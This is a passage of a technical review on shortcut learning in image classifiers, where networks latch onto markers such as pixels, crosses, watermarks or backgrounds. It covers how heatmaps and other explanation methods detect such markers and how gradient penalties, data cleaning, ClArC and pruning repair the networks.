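| 100% | Near 10% |
| 90% | About 70% |
| 70% | Higher, but still below 90% |
| None | About 90% |

Most of the drop in the score comes from marking the last tenth of the images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, so when 90% are marked, about 5,000 have no pixel, and the network can fit those only by using the photograph itself. Those 5,000 are apparently enough for it to learn a good deal about the ten classes. Weight decay, which keeps weights small and is commonly used to help a network generalize, lowered the score further when only some images had the pixel.

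As with any marker-absent test, these scores leave open whether the network would still follow a pixel that pointed to another class.

*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* found that ResNet-18's preference for a class's blue circle over other classes' features fell roughly linearly as fewer of that class's training images contained the circle. This suggests that a marker's influence in a conflict test weakens gradually as it appears in fewer training images, even if accuracy without the marker recovers quickly. The images were simple drawings, so the result may not carry over to photographs or handwriting.

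Marking only some of the classes has a different effect. Malhotra and colleagues added the pixel to three of the ten classes. VGG-16 classified the seven unmarked classes with nearly 90% accuracy, so it was learning to recognize objects. But it didn't extend what it learned to the three marked classes, where it scored nearly 100% with the pixel and below 10% without it. The score without the pixel was probably so low because every training image without a pixel belonged to an unmarked class, so a missing pixel was evidence against the right answer.

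*White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* trained a network with two convolutional layers on a set in which half the 0s had a corner patch and the label 1. The network classified unmarked test digits almost perfectly, but when every test 0 had the patch, it labelled all of them 1. The same thing happened with 8s that had a c-shaped patch in the top-right corner and the label 9.

The result shows that a small network can learn to read digits and respond to a marker at the same time. Because the labels were changed, it doesn't show that the network would otherwise have relied on the patch over the digit's shape. The test put the patch only on 0s, so it also doesn't show whether the network learned that any digit with the patch is a 1, or only that a 0 with the patch is. Testing the patch on a 7 would help distinguish these rules.

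### Digits on photographs

Hidayat varied how hard the marker was to learn instead of how often it appeared. Each digit is a black silhouette on a CIFAR-10 photograph, and each class has its own set of N photographs, with N ranging from 1 to 64. In training, the background always identifies the digit, so a network can label every training image by recognizing ten photographs when N = 1 or 640 when N = 64.

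One test, a conflict test, reshuffles the backgrounds used in training, so the photographs that went with one digit now go with another. The other test uses photographs that were not used in training, which provide no learned cue but may cause errors because they are new. Hidayat trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 62,000 weights, with squared error as the loss. He also averaged the outputs of eight separately trained copies.

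| Photographs per digit | Backgrounds in the test | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Familiar, reshuffled | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | New | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| 8 | Familiar, reshuffled | 71.3% | 88.4% |

With four photographs per digit, averaging across networks helped much more on new backgrounds than on misleading ones. This may be because the networks make different mistakes on an unfamiliar photograph, and these partly cancel out. A familiar photograph from another class leads them all to the same wrong answer, which averaging can't correct.

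Hidayat also counted how often the network predicted the digit paired with the background in training. With one or two photographs per digit, it did so almost every time. With eight, it did so on 26.9% of the images and was correct on 71.3%. If every background was misleading, these answers cover 98.2% of the images, so nearly all the network's mistakes came from following the background. With 32 or more, a single LeNet scored above 91%.

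LeNet scored about 94% when Hidayat trained and tested it on digits with no background. The silhouettes were therefore clear enough to classify, and the low scores with few photographs came from how the network used the backgrounds.

The choice of loss function made a large difference at intermediate values of N. With eight photographs per digit, switching from squared error to cross-entropy reduced a single LeNet's score by 33.1 percentage points, to about 38%. With 64 photographs per digit, cross-entropy did slightly better. The drop fits the earlier argument that a network trained with squared error can still learn a slow feature after a fast one, whereas under cross-entropy the fast feature can prevent the network from learning the slow one. The experiment didn't test that explanation directly.

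Two larger networks, with about three and six times as many weights as LeNet, followed the backgrounds more than LeNet did. At eight photographs per digit, they scored 13.0% and 26.6% on the reshuffled test. Hidayat suggests that a larger network can memorize more photographs before learning the digits becomes easier. The larger of the two scored higher, however, so size alone doesn't predict the score. All the networks used the same training settings, and Hidayat left out some runs of the larger ones that failed to learn even the original pairing of backgrounds and digits.

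### The results side by side

For comparison, the last column of the table below gives the approximate score of a classifier that used only the marker. In the third column, the results for Decoy MNIST, shiftMNIST and ColorMNIST are for the training images. The others are for new images marked by the same rule, except where noted.

| Dataset and marker | Classifier | Marker as in training | Marker changed | Marker alone |
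|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST (2017): shade of a corner square | Fully connected network | 99.6% | 55%, random shades | 10% |
| Binary shiftMNIST (2018): place of one pixel | ResNet | 100% | 26%, pixel removed | 10% |
| Textured shiftMNIST (2018): background texture | ResNet | 100% | 12%, random textures | 10% |
| ColorMNIST (2020): color of the digit | Convolutional network | 100% | 23%, colors shuffled or inverted | 0 to 10% |
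| Brightness-confounded 2s and 6s (2019) | Random forest | 96% | 58%, link broken | 50% |
| Relabelled 0s (2019): corner patch on half the 0s | Convolutional network | Nearly perfect on unmarked digits | 0% on 0s with the patch | 0% |
| Photographs (2020): place and color of one pixel | VGG-16, first trained on unmarked photographs | Nearly 100% | 0%, another class's pixel | 0% |
| Four image datasets (2026): place of a white patch | Convolutional, fully connected and transformer networks | Nearly 100% | Much lower, patch removed | About 10% |
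| Digits on photographs (2026): eight backgrounds per digit | LeNet | High | 71.3%, backgrounds reshuffled | 0% |

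## Can explanation methods reveal that a model reads the marker?

A network that reads only the crosses scores very well on the matched test. The conflict test exposes the fault, but only someone who already suspects the crosses would think of moving them. Explanation methods are meant to help people without that suspicion by showing what in an image led a network to its answer.

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added a false cue, such as a hospital tag, to between 0 and 100% of the X-rays that showed the condition, and the test X-rays had the cue in the same proportion. Scores on this matched test were misleading because they rose as the cue became more common and were almost perfect at 100%, when the classifiers had the most opportunity to rely on the cue instead of the heart.

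The most common explanation for an image classifier is an attribution heatmap, which scores how much each pixel contributed to the output. If a network reads the cross, the heatmap should ideally give the cross's pixels high scores.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Lapuschkin and colleagues made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the network's score for one class and works backwards layer by layer, dividing the score among the units that produced it, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit's or pixel's share is its relevance.

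Let zᵢⱼ be what unit i contributes to unit j in the next layer, which is usually i's activation multiplied by the weight between them. If i supplies a tenth of j's input, it receives a tenth of j's relevance. Adding up what i receives from every unit it feeds into gives the basic rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Suppose a white pixel in the cross and a white pixel in the digit feed two hidden units, A and B. The network gives the class "3" a score of 4, and the backward pass has so far assigned a relevance of 3 to A and 1 to B.

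| | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross pixel | 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9/1.0) × 3 + (0.2/0.8) × 1 = 2.95 |
| Digit pixel | 0.1 | 0.6 | (0.1/1.0) × 3 + (0.6/0.8) × 1 = 1.05 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.00 |

The two pixels' relevances add up to the original score of 4. This property, called conservation, holds because the shares of each unit's relevance always add up to 1. It lets a user add up the relevance of all five pixels in the cross and compare the total with the digit's. In this example, the cross pixel accounts for about 74% of the score.

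Sensitivity analysis, an older method, produces a heatmap of how much a slight change to each pixel would change the classifier's score. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that this heatmap describes changes in the score, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score itself among the pixels.

The basic rule can give extreme results when contributions have opposite signs. If the cross pixel contributes 1.0 to a unit and the digit pixel contributes −0.9, the total is only 0.1. If the unit's relevance is 1, it then passes 10 to the cross and −9 to the digit. A variant called the ε-rule moves the total slightly away from zero before dividing by it. With ε = 0.1, the pixels get 5 and −4.5, which are less extreme but add up to only half the original relevance. Another variant, the αβ-rule, distributes relevance separately over positive and negative contributions. With α = 1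 and β = 0 it ignores the negative ones, so the cross gets 1 and the digit gets 0. Different rules can therefore produce quite different heatmaps for the same network and image.

The basic rule also gives no relevance to a pixel whose value is 0, because that pixel contributes nothing to any unit. Black pixels in MNIST have a value of 0, so even if a network has learned that a missing cross is evidence against a 6, the black pixels where the cross should be get no relevance.

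How the image is stored matters for the same reason. If a builder stores white as 0 and black as 1, and adjusts the first layer's weights and biases to compensate, the network gives the same answers as before, but the white cross now gets no relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues had a similar problem with black backgrounds in video games, and used a different rule in the lowest layers so that black pixels could receive relevance.

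### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Nobody can inspect a heatmap for every image in a large dataset, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person only has to look at a few groups. SpRAy computes LRP heatmaps for the images of one class, shrinks them to a common size, and links each heatmap to the ones most like it. It then applies spectral clustering, which finds groups with many links inside them and few between them.

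The number of groups comes from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. Each completely separate group produces an eigenvalue of zero, and groups with only a few links between them produce eigenvalues close to zero. For example, a large jump after the second-smallest eigenvalue suggests two groups, and so possibly two strategies for recognizing the same class.

The analysis found a fault that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes of a photograph collection. Their network needed square images, so they had padded the edges of the photographs. In pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

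In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) tested the method on digits with a known marker. They made ten versions of MNIST, one for each digit. In each version, they gave about 20% of that digit's images a distinctive color and left all other images white. They trained a small convolutional network on each version, then colored every validation image to see which networks the color would mislead.

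They also sorted the heatmaps for each marked digit into two clusters and calculated a separability score, which is high when the clusters are far apart compared with the spread inside them. The score was high for 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. The networks for all of these digits except 1 classified fewer than 30% of the colored images correctly, compared with 98 to 99% of the clean ones, so the clusters pointed to a real fault in those five networks.

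The method was wrong about two of the others. The network with colored 8s often labelled other colored digits as 8, but its separability score was close to 0. The network with colored 1s had a high score, even though color caused comparatively few errors. The score was correctly low for the networks with colored 2s and 4s, which had barely learned to connect the color with the class. Anders and colleagues also tried the score on ImageNet and concluded that a high value is a strong sign of a Clever Hans strategy, but that a low value does not rule one out.

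This check was easier than one on Confounded MNIST would be. Four-fifths of each marked class had no color, so the network had to handle two kinds of image, whose heatmaps could form separate clusters. In the position design, every 3 has a cross in the same place, so a network that read only the crosses would probably produce much the same heatmap for every 3. Clustering one class at a time would then find a single group and nothing unusual, although someone looking at a typical heatmap from that group might notice the cross.

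Anders and colleagues also looked for outliers in a network's hidden activations, a technique designed to find backdoors. They put a 3-by-3-pixel grey patch on a quarter of the airplane images in CIFAR-10. In a second dataset, they put the patch on a tenth of all images and relabelled those images as airplanes.

The measure of success was AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen image with the patch gets a higher outlier score than one without it. The AUC was 1.0 for the relabelled images but barely above 0.5, the level of guessing, for the correctly labelled airplanes. A cat labelled as an airplane stands out from the other images in that class much more than an airplane with a patch does. Confounded MNIST also leaves labels unchanged, so this technique would probably miss its crosses.

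### Heatmaps that highlight markers the network ignores

A highlighted cross is evidence of a fault only if the cross would be less prominent in the heatmap of a network without the fault. Adebayo and colleagues compared networks that relied on a false cue with networks that did not, using the spurious score described earlier to tell them apart. Their images were hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and the false cues were a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

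For images with the tag, they compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. Their visual similarity score is close to 0 for two random images. They treat scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and above 0.75 as high.

| Heatmap method | Hands: network relies on tag | Hands: network ignores tag | Dogs: network relies on tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
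| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods use the network's gradients. On the hand X-rays, they highlighted the tag more clearly for the network that relied on it than for the one that ignored it. On the dog photographs, there was little difference, and the plain gradient came closer to the ideal "tag only" heatmap for the network that ignored the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

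Adebayo and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether explanations help someone who does not know what the cue is. Such a person might inspect only images without the tag, where no heatmap can highlight it. They compared the heatmaps of faulty and normal networks on these images and concluded that the heatmaps would not alert the user.

Their figures only partly support this. On hand X-rays, the similarity for three of the four methods was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on their scale, so the two networks' heatmaps did look different. But a user with only one network has no normal network to compare it with, and a different-looking heatmap does not suggest a tag.

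The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. For concept activation, the user supplies example images of a concept, such as the tag, and the method measures how much the network's output depends on that concept. When the researchers tested for the cues themselves, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only genuine medical concepts, the results for faulty and normal networks were too similar to tell apart. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. For a faulty network, more of the top-ranked images contained the cue, but the user had to start with a test image that contained the cue and recognize what the listed images had in common.

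Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The table gives the median ratings for the classifier that relied on a false cue.

| What participants saw | Not told about possible false cues | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
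| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only concept activation led them to reject the faulty classifier, and only when they knew to look for a false cue. Some of the caution was indiscriminate, since participants who saw the training-point ranking gave both the faulty and the normal classifier a median rating of 3.

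Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) make a stronger criticism in *Feature salience*. They argue that heatmaps mostly show what is visually prominent in the test image, whatever the network has learned. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half the images of each class in the second, which made it uninformative, and on no images in the third. They trained convolutional networks on each version, with five random splits of the data and five random starts.

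The networks trained with the class-specific watermark had learned to use it. Their average AUC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on test images marked the same way, 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes, and 0.86 without it. The networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored about 0.89 on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then used five methods, including two forms of LRP, to make heatmaps for the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it.

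Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the heatmap method. Whether the watermark had been class-specific or uninformative in training explained only 2 to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in the networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

The researchers also reversed the color encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones had low values. Classification accuracy hardly changed. But LRP's ε-rule and one other method now assigned less importance to the watermark's area when the watermark was present than when it was absent. This agrees with LRP's arithmetic, in which a pixel's contribution is proportional to its value. LRP's αβ-rule still highlighted the watermark.

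A second experiment darkened half the animals in a dataset and lightened half the vehicles. Networks trained on these images relied heavily on lightness, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class. Even so, most of the heatmap methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained.

There are reasons not to dismiss heatmaps altogether. Clark and colleagues ignored the sign of the scores, so evidence for a dog and evidence against one looked the same. They used one type of convolutional network and each method's default settings. A network may also need to detect an uninformative watermark in order to discount it and classify the animal underneath, so giving the watermark some importance may be justified. The effect of training was small but consistent, and it might have been larger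 if the watermark had matched the class perfectly, as the crosses in Confounded MNIST do.

The cross is fully white, has sharp edges and stands on a black margin, which are the properties Clark and colleagues warn about. A heatmap might highlight it even for a network trained with crosses in random places.

### Explanations that found the false cue

The chest X-ray experiment produced better results. Sun and colleagues used three false cues: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines and a slanted dark area covering the bottom of the image. They compared six explanation methods on images where adding or removing the cue changed the classifier's answer. They measured the share of the cue's pixels that fell among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution, and how much the explanation changed when the cue was added. A good method should highlight the cue more when the classifier depends on it.

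SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP hides different combinations of image regions to estimate how much each region contributes to the score. It found the tag very well but had trouble with the vertical lines, probably because the lines, unlike the small tag, did not fit inside one of its regions. Attri-Net is a classifier with a built-in explanation. It maps the evidence for each disease, then makes its prediction from that map. In the examples Sun and colleagues show, it was the only method that highlighted the lines in a way people could interpret. However, it can't explain an already trained network.

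Guided Backpropagation did poorly because it highlighted the cue to a similar degree whether or not the cue had been in the training data. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, it had highlighted the tag more clearly than the other three heatmap methods did, including for networks that ignored the tag.

In the case most like Confounded MNIST, every positive training image had the cue. Some results are missing for this case because no test image changed class when the cue was added or removed.

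Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with sound in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*. They added a cough at a random moment to every recording labelled "happy" in a set of emotional speech recordings. The AUC for recognizing happy speech rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so the classifier had learned to use the coughs.

Their explanation method divides a recording into segments of a tenth of a second. It makes about 3,000 copies with different groups of segments silenced, runs the classifier on them, and trains a random forest to predict the classifier's score from which segments were silent. The method then ranks the segments by how much they matter to the forest's predictions. To see how well this ranking located the coughs, the researchers calculated a second AUC, the probability that a segment with a cough ranks above one without. It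 averaged 0.92.

For one recording, Bolaños and colleagues also explained a classifier trained on the original speech. The word "great" received the most importance, but the cough received some too, perhaps because the training data contained few coughs. They don't report how often, on average, this classifier's explanations picked out the coughs, so we can't tell from the 0.92 alone how well the method separates a faulty classifier from a sound one.

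These successes don't contradict the failures. Sun and colleagues and Bolaños and colleagues knew what the cue was and measured whether the explanation found it. They did not test whether someone unaware of the cue would notice it, and Sun and colleagues leave such experiments for future work. The methods also differ in that SHAP and the audio method change the input and run the classifier again, which makes them a kind of experiment, while the heatmaps in the two critical studies come from passing signals back through the network. This difference can't fully explain the results, because LIME, which also changes the input, was not among the best methods for the X-rays.

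A highlighted cross is strong evidence that a network reads the crosses only if the method rarely highlights crosses that a network ignores. Suppose a user thinks there is an even chance that a network reads the crosses, and the method highlights them in 95% of networks that do. If it also highlights them in 10% of networks that don't, a highlighted cross raises the probability to about 90%. If it highlights them in 90% of networks that don't, the probability rises only to about 51%. These figures are invented, but the results of Clark and colleagues suggest that some common methods are closer to the second case.

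### Moving the cross to test a heatmap

A heatmap that highlights the cross suggests a testable hypothesis. If the heatmaps for 3s are bright at row 1, column 19, the network may be outputting 3 because of the cross there. A conflict test, such as putting that cross on 7s, will show whether the network outputs 3 for them too.

After the cross is moved, the network's answers are more informative than a second set of heatmaps. If the heatmap method responds only to bright edges, the highlighted spot will move with the cross even when the network doesn't use it. The answer will change only if the network uses the cross. Pfungst studied Hans in the same two stages, first observing him and then experimenting.

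Researchers who find a suspicious heatmap often run this kind of test. Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the source tag from the horse photographs onto a picture of a car, and the model's prediction changed to "horse". *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) added a logo, like one on garbage trucks in the training data, to 400 test photographs of trucks.

When the user already suspects a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise using an image that contains the cue and a heatmap that explains the score for the class that goes with it. For a 7 with the cross for 3, the heatmap should therefore explain the score for 3. A heatmap for the score for 7 might show only the digit's strokes.

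A heatmap is easier to interpret when it can be compared with one from a control network. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that compares three networks: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. For each network, OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their average importance across a whole test set. The tested network is probably using the attribute if its ranking is closer to the attribute network's than the balanced network's ranking is.

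For the digits, the balanced network could be one trained with crosses in random places. Any importance the crosses get only because they are bright should then appear in both rankings. The user of OSCAR doesn't need to know where in the image the cue is, but needs to suspect a particular attribute and have labels for it. Achara and colleagues tested the method on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, and found that its measurements reflected how strongly the attribute was associated with the label in training.

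### Color, size and missing markers

A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but often not which property of that area the network is using. In ColorMNIST, the digit's strokes carry both the color and the shape. A network that reads only color and one that reads only shape could both have heatmaps with bright strokes, so a user would see nothing wrong with either. In Decoy MNIST, a bright corner would suggest that the grey square matters, but not that its shade gives the class. People often add the scores for the red, green and blue channels together to draw a heatmap, which discards information about color, so Anders and colleagues kept them separate when they analyzed the colored digits.

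Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, note that attribution methods can also miss a network's sensitivity to an object's size or position. If one class of digits were always slightly larger than the others, the heatmap might highlight the digits' outlines, as we would also expect from a network that reads their shape. Bender, Delzer and colleagues add that these methods can't highlight the absence of a feature, which matters in the one-class design, where a missing cross is also a clue.

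Bender and colleagues use counterfactual explanations, in which a generative model alters an image just enough to change the classifier's answer. A person then judges whether the intended feature has changed. If the altered version of a 3 still looks like a 3 but has a different color or no cross, the classifier's answer depended on something other than the digit's shape. Unlike a heatmap, the altered image shows which property had to change.

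Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction to specific regions of training images. They report that this revealed shortcuts based on small patches, which ordinary attribution methods had missed. For a 7 misclassified as a 3, the method might highlight the top-right corners of the training 3s, where a user could see the same cross in each.

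## Can such a model be made to read the digit?

If every training image has the cross for its digit, the images and labels don't determine which feature the network should use. Suppose one builder wants a program that names the digit, and another wants one that reports where the cross is, using the labels 0 to 9 for the ten places. Both would use the same training set, so a training method that receives nothing else must give them the same network. For a 3 with the cross for 7, the first builder needs the answer 3 and the second needs 7, so the network's answer will be wrong for at least one of them.

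More images of the same kind wouldn't help, because a model could still label them correctly by reading either the digit or the marker. Fixing the model requires information that isn't in the labelled images. Some of it can come from the network's design, as when Malhotra and colleagues gave VGG-16 fixed filters that barely respond to a single pixel, but usually the user has to supply it.

| What the user supplies | Method | If every training image has the correct cross |
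|---|---|---|
| A mask over the marker | Penalizing the masked pixels, or erasing the marker | Can work |
| Copies with the marker moved | Training on counterexamples | Can work |
| Labels for which images have the marker | Projection in a hidden layer | Needs a class with both marked and unmarked images |
| A few clean images | Pruning | Works only if the network has also learned the digit |
| Images of every class with every marker, labelled as such | Group-robust training, last-layer retraining | Not applicable |
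| Several training sets | Invariant learning | Works only if the cross is less reliable in some of them |
| A person's judgement of altered images | Counterfactual distillation | Can work |

### Penalizing use of the marker

Ross and colleagues repaired their Decoy MNIST network by changing the loss. The user supplies a mask, A, which is 1 for every pixel that shouldn't matter and 0 elsewhere. Training then penalizes the input gradient at the masked pixels, which measures how much the outputs would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. For images n, pixels d, classes k, predicted probabilities p and weights θ, the loss is:

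```
L =   Σ_n Σ_k  −y[n,k] · log p[n,k]
    + λ1 · Σ_n Σ_d ( A[n,d] · ∂/∂x[n,d] Σ_k log p[n,k] )²
    + λ2 · Σ_i θ[i]²
```

The top line is the usual cross-entropy, the middle line is the penalty on masked pixels, and the bottom line keeps the weights small.

The linear example with two classes shows how the penalty works. If w₂ is the weight on the cross and p is the probability of one class, the sum of the two log-probabilities is log p + log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to the cross input is (1 − 2p)w₂, so masking the cross adds

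λ₁(1 − 2p)²w₂²

to the loss for each image. At p = 0.99 this is 0.96λ₁w₂². A large λ₁ therefore drives w₂ towards zero, and the classifier has to reach its margin with the digit. A penalty on the gradient of p itself would be only about 0.0001λ₁w₂² at the same point, so it would almost vanish once the network became confident. Ross and colleagues report that the version with logarithms worked best in practice.

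Masking the grey squares raised the network's accuracy on images with random shades from 55% to about 96%, the level it reaches on plain MNIST. The mask worked even though the shade identified the digit in every training image.

Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ₁ when the validation images are marked the same way as the training images. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the penalty are about equal. They set λ₁ to 1,000 in most experiments and found that a value ten times higher or lower made little difference. The network did no better than guessing when λ₁ was far too high.

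The user doesn't have to mask every image. Ross and colleagues made a set of tiny colored images that two different rules could classify equally well. Masking about 1,000 of them, or 5% of the set, was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other. Fifty masked images were enough when every training step included some of them.

For Confounded MNIST, the mask should probably cover all ten places where the cross appears in training, on every image. If only the white pixels were penalized, a network could still use the black ones, because nine empty places identify the tenth as reliably as the cross does.

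A network can have a small gradient at the cross and still rely on the cross. The gradient measures the effect of tiny changes in brightness, whereas moving a cross turns white pixels black and black pixels white. Anders and colleagues also cite research in which a network's attributions changed almost arbitrarily while its predictions stayed the same, and conclude that penalties of this kind can't guarantee a repair. The best evidence for the Decoy MNIST repair is therefore the score on random shades.

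Ross and colleagues also tried to do without the user's mask. They trained a network normally, masked the pixels with the largest gradients, and trained another network with the penalty applied to those pixels. On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to reach the plain MNIST score. A person still has to compare the networks and choose, because neither the labels nor the procedure can show which one reads the digits. If the original network had read the digits, the penalty would have pushed the next one towards the squares.

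### Erasing the marker

A user with a mask could also erase the marker and retrain the model. Erasing the marker is easy in Confounded MNIST, where painting the five pixels black restores nearly every original image. It is harder when the marker is spread out or overlaps the digit.

Schnake and colleagues studied this problem with the three watermarks they had added to the 6s: a stripe, a dotted line and a signature. Their method, DictXAI, describes each image as a sum of small patterns, called atoms, from a dictionary. On MNIST, atoms learned from the data tend to look like pieces of pen stroke. For an image x, the method finds the coefficients αⱼ of the atoms dⱼ that minimize

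½‖Σⱼ αⱼdⱼ − x‖² + λ Σⱼ |αⱼ|.

The squared term makes the sum resemble the image, and the other term keeps most coefficients at zero. The method stores what the atoms don't reproduce in a remainder, so the sum and the remainder together equal the exact image. Relevance propagation can then divide the network's score among the atoms instead of the pixels.

In the watermark experiment, the researchers learned a dictionary of 400 atoms from the marked images. They ranked the atoms by how much of their relevance fell on the watermark, using an oracle mask that gives the watermark's location. They then removed the highest-ranked atoms from the images, retrained the classifier, and tested it on images where the watermark no longer indicated a 6.

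| Watermark | Atoms removed at the best score | Gap to a network trained on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 2.8% | 0.7 points |
| Dotted line | 5.8% | 0.0 points |
| Signature | 1.0% | 0.2 points |

Selecting single pixels by their relevance removed a larger share of the image, between 5.7% and 9.6%. Methods that removed Fourier or wavelet patterns distorted the whole image. They did no better than the unrepaired network on the stripe and the dotted line.

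The oracle mask assumes that someone already knows where the watermark is. Schnake and colleagues use the mask to imitate a person picking out the suspicious atoms, but they didn't test whether people can do this. The experiment therefore shows that the method can separate a known marker from a digit, which is much easier than discovering an unknown one.

The small gaps also warrant caution. They appear to come from the best point on each accuracy curve, which a user could find only with test images that break the correlation. The test set has about 500 images, so 0.2 points is about one image. Only a fifth of the test images had a watermark, which also makes any loss the watermark caused look smaller.

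The paper also describes the retraining in two different ways. According to the main text, the researchers trained a new network from scratch on the cleaned training images. According to the supplement, they trained the existing networks for ten more passes on a cleaned version of the marked test set. If the supplement is right, they probably trained the networks on the same digits they later used to test them. The clean reference network would have had the same advantage, so the comparison would still be fair, but it would be weaker evidence of performance on new digits.

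Cleaning the data does have an advantage over repairing a single network, since anyone can train other networks on the cleaned images later.

### Moving the marker in the training images

Someone who can draw the cross can also break its link to the label by making counterexamples. For instance, they can copy a training 3, put the cross in a random place and keep the label 3. Anders and colleagues describe an interactive version in which a person inspects explanations during training, then copies the affected images and replaces the artifact in the copies with noise or another pattern.

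If the builder keeps the original images and adds c random copies of each, the share of images with the correct cross is

(1 + 0.1c) / (1 + c).

The cross still matches the digit in 55% of training images with one copy per image and in 19% with nine, so it remains a useful clue. Such a leftover correlation can matter: Nagarajan and colleagues found that networks relied more on a spurious feature when images in which it agreed with the label merely outnumbered the others. The builder can remove the clue by making ten versions of each image, one with the cross at each training place. Each digit then appears equally often with each cross position, so the position gives no information about the label.

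The simplest alternative is to delete the marked images. Anders and colleagues object that this also discards everything else the network could have learned from those images. In Confounded MNIST, deleting them would leave no training images.

### Projecting the marker out of a hidden layer

A user may know which images have a marker but be unable to mask or redraw it, for instance when it is a faint tint over the whole image. Anders and colleagues developed Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) for such cases. It looks for a direction in one of the network's hidden layers that corresponds to the marker, and gives every image the same value along that direction.

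In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender compare several versions of this method with other repairs. The way of finding the direction that usually worked best for them starts from the layer's activations, a, and a label, q, which is 1 for marked images and 0 for unmarked ones:

v = cov(a, q) / var(q).

All the images should come from the same class. Otherwise, v will mix the marker with whatever else distinguishes the classes, including the digit's shape.

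After scaling v to length 1, the projective version of ClArC replaces each activation vector with

a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v,

where z is the average for unmarked images. If v = (0, 1) and z = (3, 1), an image with activations (2, 5) becomes (2, 1). Its first value stays the same, and its second becomes the average for an unmarked image.

The projection also removes any part of the digit's representation that lies along v. The digit's signal is unchanged if its direction is at right angles to v, but only half its length survives if the angle between them is 30 degrees. This angle can differ between layers, so the choice of layer matters a great deal.

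In the position design, every 3 has its cross, so q is the same for all of them, its variance is zero, and the formula for v is undefined. The builder would first have to create some 3s without a cross, and repeat this for each of the ten places. ClArC is better suited to the one-class design with some unmarked 6s, because it has a single marker and the builder can compare marked and unmarked 6s.

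Another version adds the marker's direction to every image instead of removing it, then trains the later layers further so that it no longer counts as evidence for one class. A third, RR-ClArC, penalizes the gradient along v. It applies the idea of Ross and colleagues to a hidden layer and needs labels for whole images instead of a mask over pixels.

### Pruning what clean images don't use

The methods described so far require the user to know what the marker is. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* addresses the case where the user has a finished network, a limited number of clean images and no sign of a fault. Its method weakens any part that the network hardly uses when processing the clean images.

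Let w_old be a weight on the output of a hidden unit, and let E[a²] be the unit's average squared activation on the clean images. The new weight w should keep the unit's contribution on those images close to what it was, but be as small as possible otherwise. In a simplified form, this means minimizing

E[a²](w − w_old)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = w_old × E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ).

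With λ = 0.1, a unit that responds to pen strokes and has an average squared activation of 2 keeps 95% of its weight. A unit that responds to a corner artifact and has an average of 0.001 on clean images keeps 1%.

A single unit may respond to both the strokes and the artifact, so pruning it would also remove its useful response to the strokes. A second version of the method first rewrites the layer's activations in terms of their principal components, which are combinations of units ordered by how much they vary across the clean images. It then weakens the components that vary little.

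The paper's test cases included the network trained on 8s with a corner artifact. The paper reports that, across its image and text experiments, pruning strongly reduced reliance on hidden markers and made accuracy more stable when the markers appeared.

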